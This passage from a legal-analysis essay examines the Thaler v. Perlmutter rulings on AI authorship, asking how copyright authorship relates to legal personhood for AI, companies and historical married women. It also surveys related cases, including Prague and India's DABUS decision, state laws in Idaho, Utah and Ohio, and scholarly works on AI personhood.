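The Municipal Court in Prague reached the opposite result in 2023. A man had asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of hands signing a contract, and a law firm had copied it from his website. The court held that an AI system cannot be an author and that the man had not proved his own part in making the picture, since his only evidence was his own statement. It also regarded a prompt as, at most, an idea. The two courts disagreed about prompts, but the claimants had also presented very different evidence.

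### Naming oneself as the author

If Abbott was right that AI users can avoid the human authorship requirement by naming themselves as the author, the requirement has little practical effect, and Thaler lost mainly because he disclosed that an AI had made the work.

Naming a person as the author is not enough once the Copyright Office knows how that person made the work. The Office refused Allen, who had named himself as sole author, and replaced Kashtanova's existing certificate with a narrower one. But it asked Allen about AI only because his prize had been in the news. The Office examines roughly half a million applications a year and relies mostly on what applicants say, so someone who hid the use of AI in a less famous picture could well get a certificate for all of it.

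A court might invalidate that certificate. It creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, but a person accused of copying can challenge it and has good reason to ask where the picture came from. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had made. An AI user who hides the AI's role takes a similar risk.

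Applicants who are open about using AI usually lose less than Allen did. In January 2026, the Copyright Office said it had registered thousands of works made using AI, up from the hundreds it had counted a year earlier. Those registrations cover only the human contributions, and because the Office asks for only a brief statement, someone reading the certificate may not be able to tell which parts of a picture are free to copy. Abbott's criticism is probably right for AI users who conceal the AI's part and never have to sue anyone.

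## Whether the ruling says anything about AI as a legal person

Howell and the D.C. Circuit decided who can be an author under the Copyright Act, but not whether an AI system could be a legal person, meaning anything the law treats as able to hold its own rights or duties. The two questions are easy to confuse because most authors are people who also own what they write.

### Authors, owners and persons

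The author is whoever originated the work, but the copyright may belong to someone else, often a publisher that has bought it. A legal person can hold rights or duties, which need not concern copyright. A being that is not an author, a copyright owner or a legal person may still have interests that count morally, for instance because it can suffer. American states protect animals from cruelty, although courts have refused to treat animals as legal persons.

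Judge Millett mentioned nineteenth-century married women who were authors but could not own their copyrights, because the rules known as coverture denied a wife property of her own. In the opinion on Justia, she gave the example of a Mrs. Terhune, whom the Supreme Court recognized in 1892 as the author of her book. The former federal judge Katherine Forrest (2024) recounts in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* that New York, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island had let married women own and control property by 1848, but the last states took another fifty years. These women had legal duties and some rights, so they were legal persons of a restricted kind, but they lacked the capacity that matters most for holding a copyright, which is the capacity to own property.

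Companies are in nearly the opposite position. A company can own property, sue, make contracts and buy copyrights. But the law treats it as an author only of works made for hire, which its employees or certain contractors create. Few people would say that a company has interests that count morally for its own sake.

A rule that AI cannot be an author doesn't imply that AI cannot be a legal person. A legislature could let AI systems hold money and be sued for the harm they cause without making them authors. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for damage, as the lawyer and former Senate aide John Ehrett (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*.

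A machine could also be an author without being a legal person. Congress could recognize a machine as the author of a picture and give the copyright to the machine's owner, without giving the machine any rights or duties. Thaler originally asked for this arrangement for his Creativity Machine. In a passage that Howell quoted, his lawyer asked the Copyright Office to acknowledge AI as an author "with any copyright ownership vesting in the AI's owner".

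Millett seems to link authorship to legal personhood in one sentence of her opinion, where she writes that "an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the statute". But she treated the ability to own property as only one of several signs of a human author, and she herself gave married women as a counterexample. If it were a strict condition, a machine would have to become at least a limited legal person before it could be an author. Even if a legislature let machines own property, the provisions on lifespans and families, and those that treat machines as tools, would still count against machines being authors.

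The main theories of legal personhood also give authorship little weight. A legal person is usually defined as a subject of legal rights or duties, a definition that *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces to the jurist John Chipman Gray. A single right or duty of any kind is enough, so an entity that cannot be an author can still be a legal person. The philosopher of law Visa Kurki instead sees personhood as a cluster of features, such as owning property, making contracts and being liable for harm. None of these is necessary or sufficient. A baby, for example, can be a legal person without being able to make a contract.

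### Howell's two footnotes

Howell came near the subject of personhood only in two footnotes. The first follows her conclusion that an author must be human. Quoting the law professor Justin Hughes, she wrote that whether the word "person" in the Copyright Act could cover non-human sentient beings was only "fun conjecture for academics".

Howell conceded that such conjecture could help show the purposes and limits of copyright as people use AI more, but she called it "an unnecessary detour". The footnote therefore leaves open whether a sentient machine could be a legal person, or even an author. Nothing in her opinion suggests that Thaler claimed the Creativity Machine was sentient.

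In her other footnote, Howell rejects Thaler's fallback theory that the picture was a work made for hire. The Act defines such a work in two ways, and she held that both require a human to prepare the work. One definition covers work by an employee within the scope of "his or her employment", and she took the pronouns to mean that only people can be employees. The other covers certain works that the parties agree in a signed document to treat as made for hire. This requires a meeting of minds and an exchange of signatures, which she considered "not possible with a non-human entity".

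This is the closest either court came to a statement about legal personhood, since making contracts is one of the ordinary powers of a legal person. As written, it is too broad, because companies are non-human entities and make contracts every day through people who act for them. Howell presumably meant that a machine has no mind that could agree to anything and no legally recognized representative. A legislature could at least provide for such a representative.

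The footnote was also unnecessary to the result. Howell had already held that the picture never had a copyright, so Thaler could not have acquired one under a work-made-for-hire rule. The D.C. Circuit rejected the work-made-for-hire theory without deciding whether a machine can be an employee. It held that a work made for hire is still a work of authorship, so a human has to create it.

### Companies as authors

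Thaler's strongest objection to the human authorship requirement is that the law already accepts authors that are not human. His lawyer told the Copyright Office in 2020 that "non-human, artificial persons such as companies can already be authors" through work made for hire. Governments can also be authors. If a film studio can be the author of a film, it is hard to see why the word "author" should exclude a machine just because it isn't human.

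The 1909 Copyright Act strengthens the objection, because it defined "author" to include an employer in the case of works made for hire. A publishing company with illustrators on its staff therefore counted as an author. Howell did not mention this clause. Her reading of the Act as limited to human creators is compatible with the clause, because the illustrators were human, but it can't mean that every legal author was human.

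Millett replied that the present Act is worded differently, providing that the hiring party "is considered the author". In her view, the word "considered" does "the critical work". A human being creates the work, and the law instantly transfers the status of author to whoever hired that person. She argued that Congress was careful not to use "author" by itself for non-human entities. Otherwise, it would have written that those who hire creators "are the author".

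The argument from the word "considered" is weak. The Act uses it for every hiring party, including a human photographer with one assistant. The word distinguishes the people and companies that hire from those who make the work, and isn't evidence that Congress was especially cautious about non-human entities. Congress had also used the plain word "author" for employers in 1909. It may have had a reason for changing the wording in 1976, but Millett cited no evidence of one.

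Her broader answer still succeeds. A company is an author only because someone else has made the work, so it is not an example of the non-human maker Thaler needed. Congress also wrote special rules into the Act for such authors, but none for machines. Works made for hire have a fixed term, since a company has no lifetime to measure, and they are exempt from the rule that lets an author's heirs end earlier transfers.

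This explains why Millett wrote that a human being must author a work "in the first instance". It does not prove that the maker has to be human, and she needed the rest of the Act to show that. A studio can be the legal author of a film that people made. But a company that owned the Creativity Machine and filed Thaler's application would have lost as he did, even though a company is a legal person and can be the author of other works.

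In India, personhood was part of the decision because the law there defines the author of a computer-generated work as the "person" who causes it to be created. The Registrar, Unnat Pandit, found that Thaler was that person. According to Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, Pandit also held that the machine, DABUS, is neither a natural person nor a juristic one, meaning a legal person other than a human being.

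Thaler's side had compared DABUS with companies and Hindu idols, both of which can be juristic persons in India. Pandit rejected the comparison, noting that DABUS had no statutory recognition, proprietary status or civil personality. The difference was legal recognition, not creative ability, since an idol cannot make a picture. Under this definition, the author of a computer-generated work must be a person who caused it to be created, so juristic personhood alone would not make DABUS the author.

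Millett acknowledged that harder questions might arise if people one day build creative machines that respond to economic incentives. Her example was Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who "might be worse than ChatGPT at writing poetry" but has intelligence comparable to a human being's. She wrote that there would be "time enough for Congress and the Copyright Office" to deal with such machines when they arose.

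The remark decided nothing, because no such machine was before the court. It also concerns incentives, which are a poor guide to whether a machine is conscious or has legal rights. A machine could respond to payment without either being true, and one that could suffer might have no use for royalties.

### The ruling in the debate on AI personhood

The ruling appears to have had little influence on the debate over whether AI should be a legal person, at least judging by three substantial works on the subject.

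Forrest published her essay in April 2024, eight months after Howell's decision. She argues that American law has never made legal personhood depend on mental ability. The law long denied full personhood to women, Black people and Indigenous people, but granted personhood to companies because it was useful, and companies later gained constitutional rights to free speech and religious exercise. She thinks judges may eventually have to consider rights for self-aware AI systems, perhaps under the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises "any person" the equal protection of the laws. But when AI causes harm, even sentient AI, she would at first still have courts look for a responsible human.

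Forrest says Thaler's copyright case turned on "statutory interpretation, not the legal status of AI". She treats it as an easy early dispute and expects the hard ones later. That is a fair reading, and it explains why her essay relies so little on the case. Both times she describes the case, she mistakenly cites *Thaler v. Vidal*, Thaler's patent case, though this does not affect her main point about it. She also cites a Reuters report on Howell's ruling, but never the ruling itself.

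Some legislators have tried to settle in advance whether AI can be a legal person. Idaho enacted a law in March 2022 under which "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". In 2024, Utah barred its courts, legislature and agencies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. Liebman, a law professor who specializes in animals, traces the history of both laws.

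Idaho passed its law before Thaler sued, so his case cannot have prompted it. The debates in both states were mainly about animals and nature. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored the Idaho bill, also warned that robots in a planned Texas brothel had been about to receive workers' rights, but Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this. In Utah, the sponsor gave the examples of a Brazilian river, an elephant in New York and dairy cows.

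Thaler's point about companies also came up in Idaho, where Senator Michelle Stennett asked how the state could recognize companies as persons but deny personhood to everything else that isn't human. Nichols replied only that her bill would not affect companies. She had already amended it because the first draft denied personhood to "animals" without excluding humans and did not expressly protect companies. Both laws apply to state law, but copyright is federal, so neither determines who is an author under the Copyright Act.

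Liebman writes that no court or jurisdiction has recognized AI as a person, apart from Saudi Arabia, which gave a robot citizenship in an apparent publicity stunt. A footnote to this statement cites the D.C. Circuit's decision as holding that AI "cannot hold the copyright to works that it creates". This confuses authorship with ownership. The court held that a machine cannot be an author, and nobody had asked it to let the machine hold the copyright, which Thaler wanted for himself.

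Ehrett, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, opposes personhood for AI and does not cite Thaler's case. He discusses Forrest's essay at length, but he expects the argument for AI personhood to draw on companies' free-speech rights and on lawsuits brought on behalf of animals. In his main example, a New York appeals court refused to treat two chimpanzees as persons because they could not bear legal duties, and he thinks the same reasoning excludes AI. Liebman objects to such decisions because babies have no legal duties either but are still persons, and neither side's argument depends on who can be an author.

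Ehrett also examines Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in late 2025, which would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from owning property, including intellectual property. He does not mention Thaler v. Perlmutter there, though Howell's footnote on contracts would have given him some support and the ban on owning intellectual property was an obvious place to bring up the case. That ban would not have blocked Thaler's claim, however, since he never wanted his machine to own anything.
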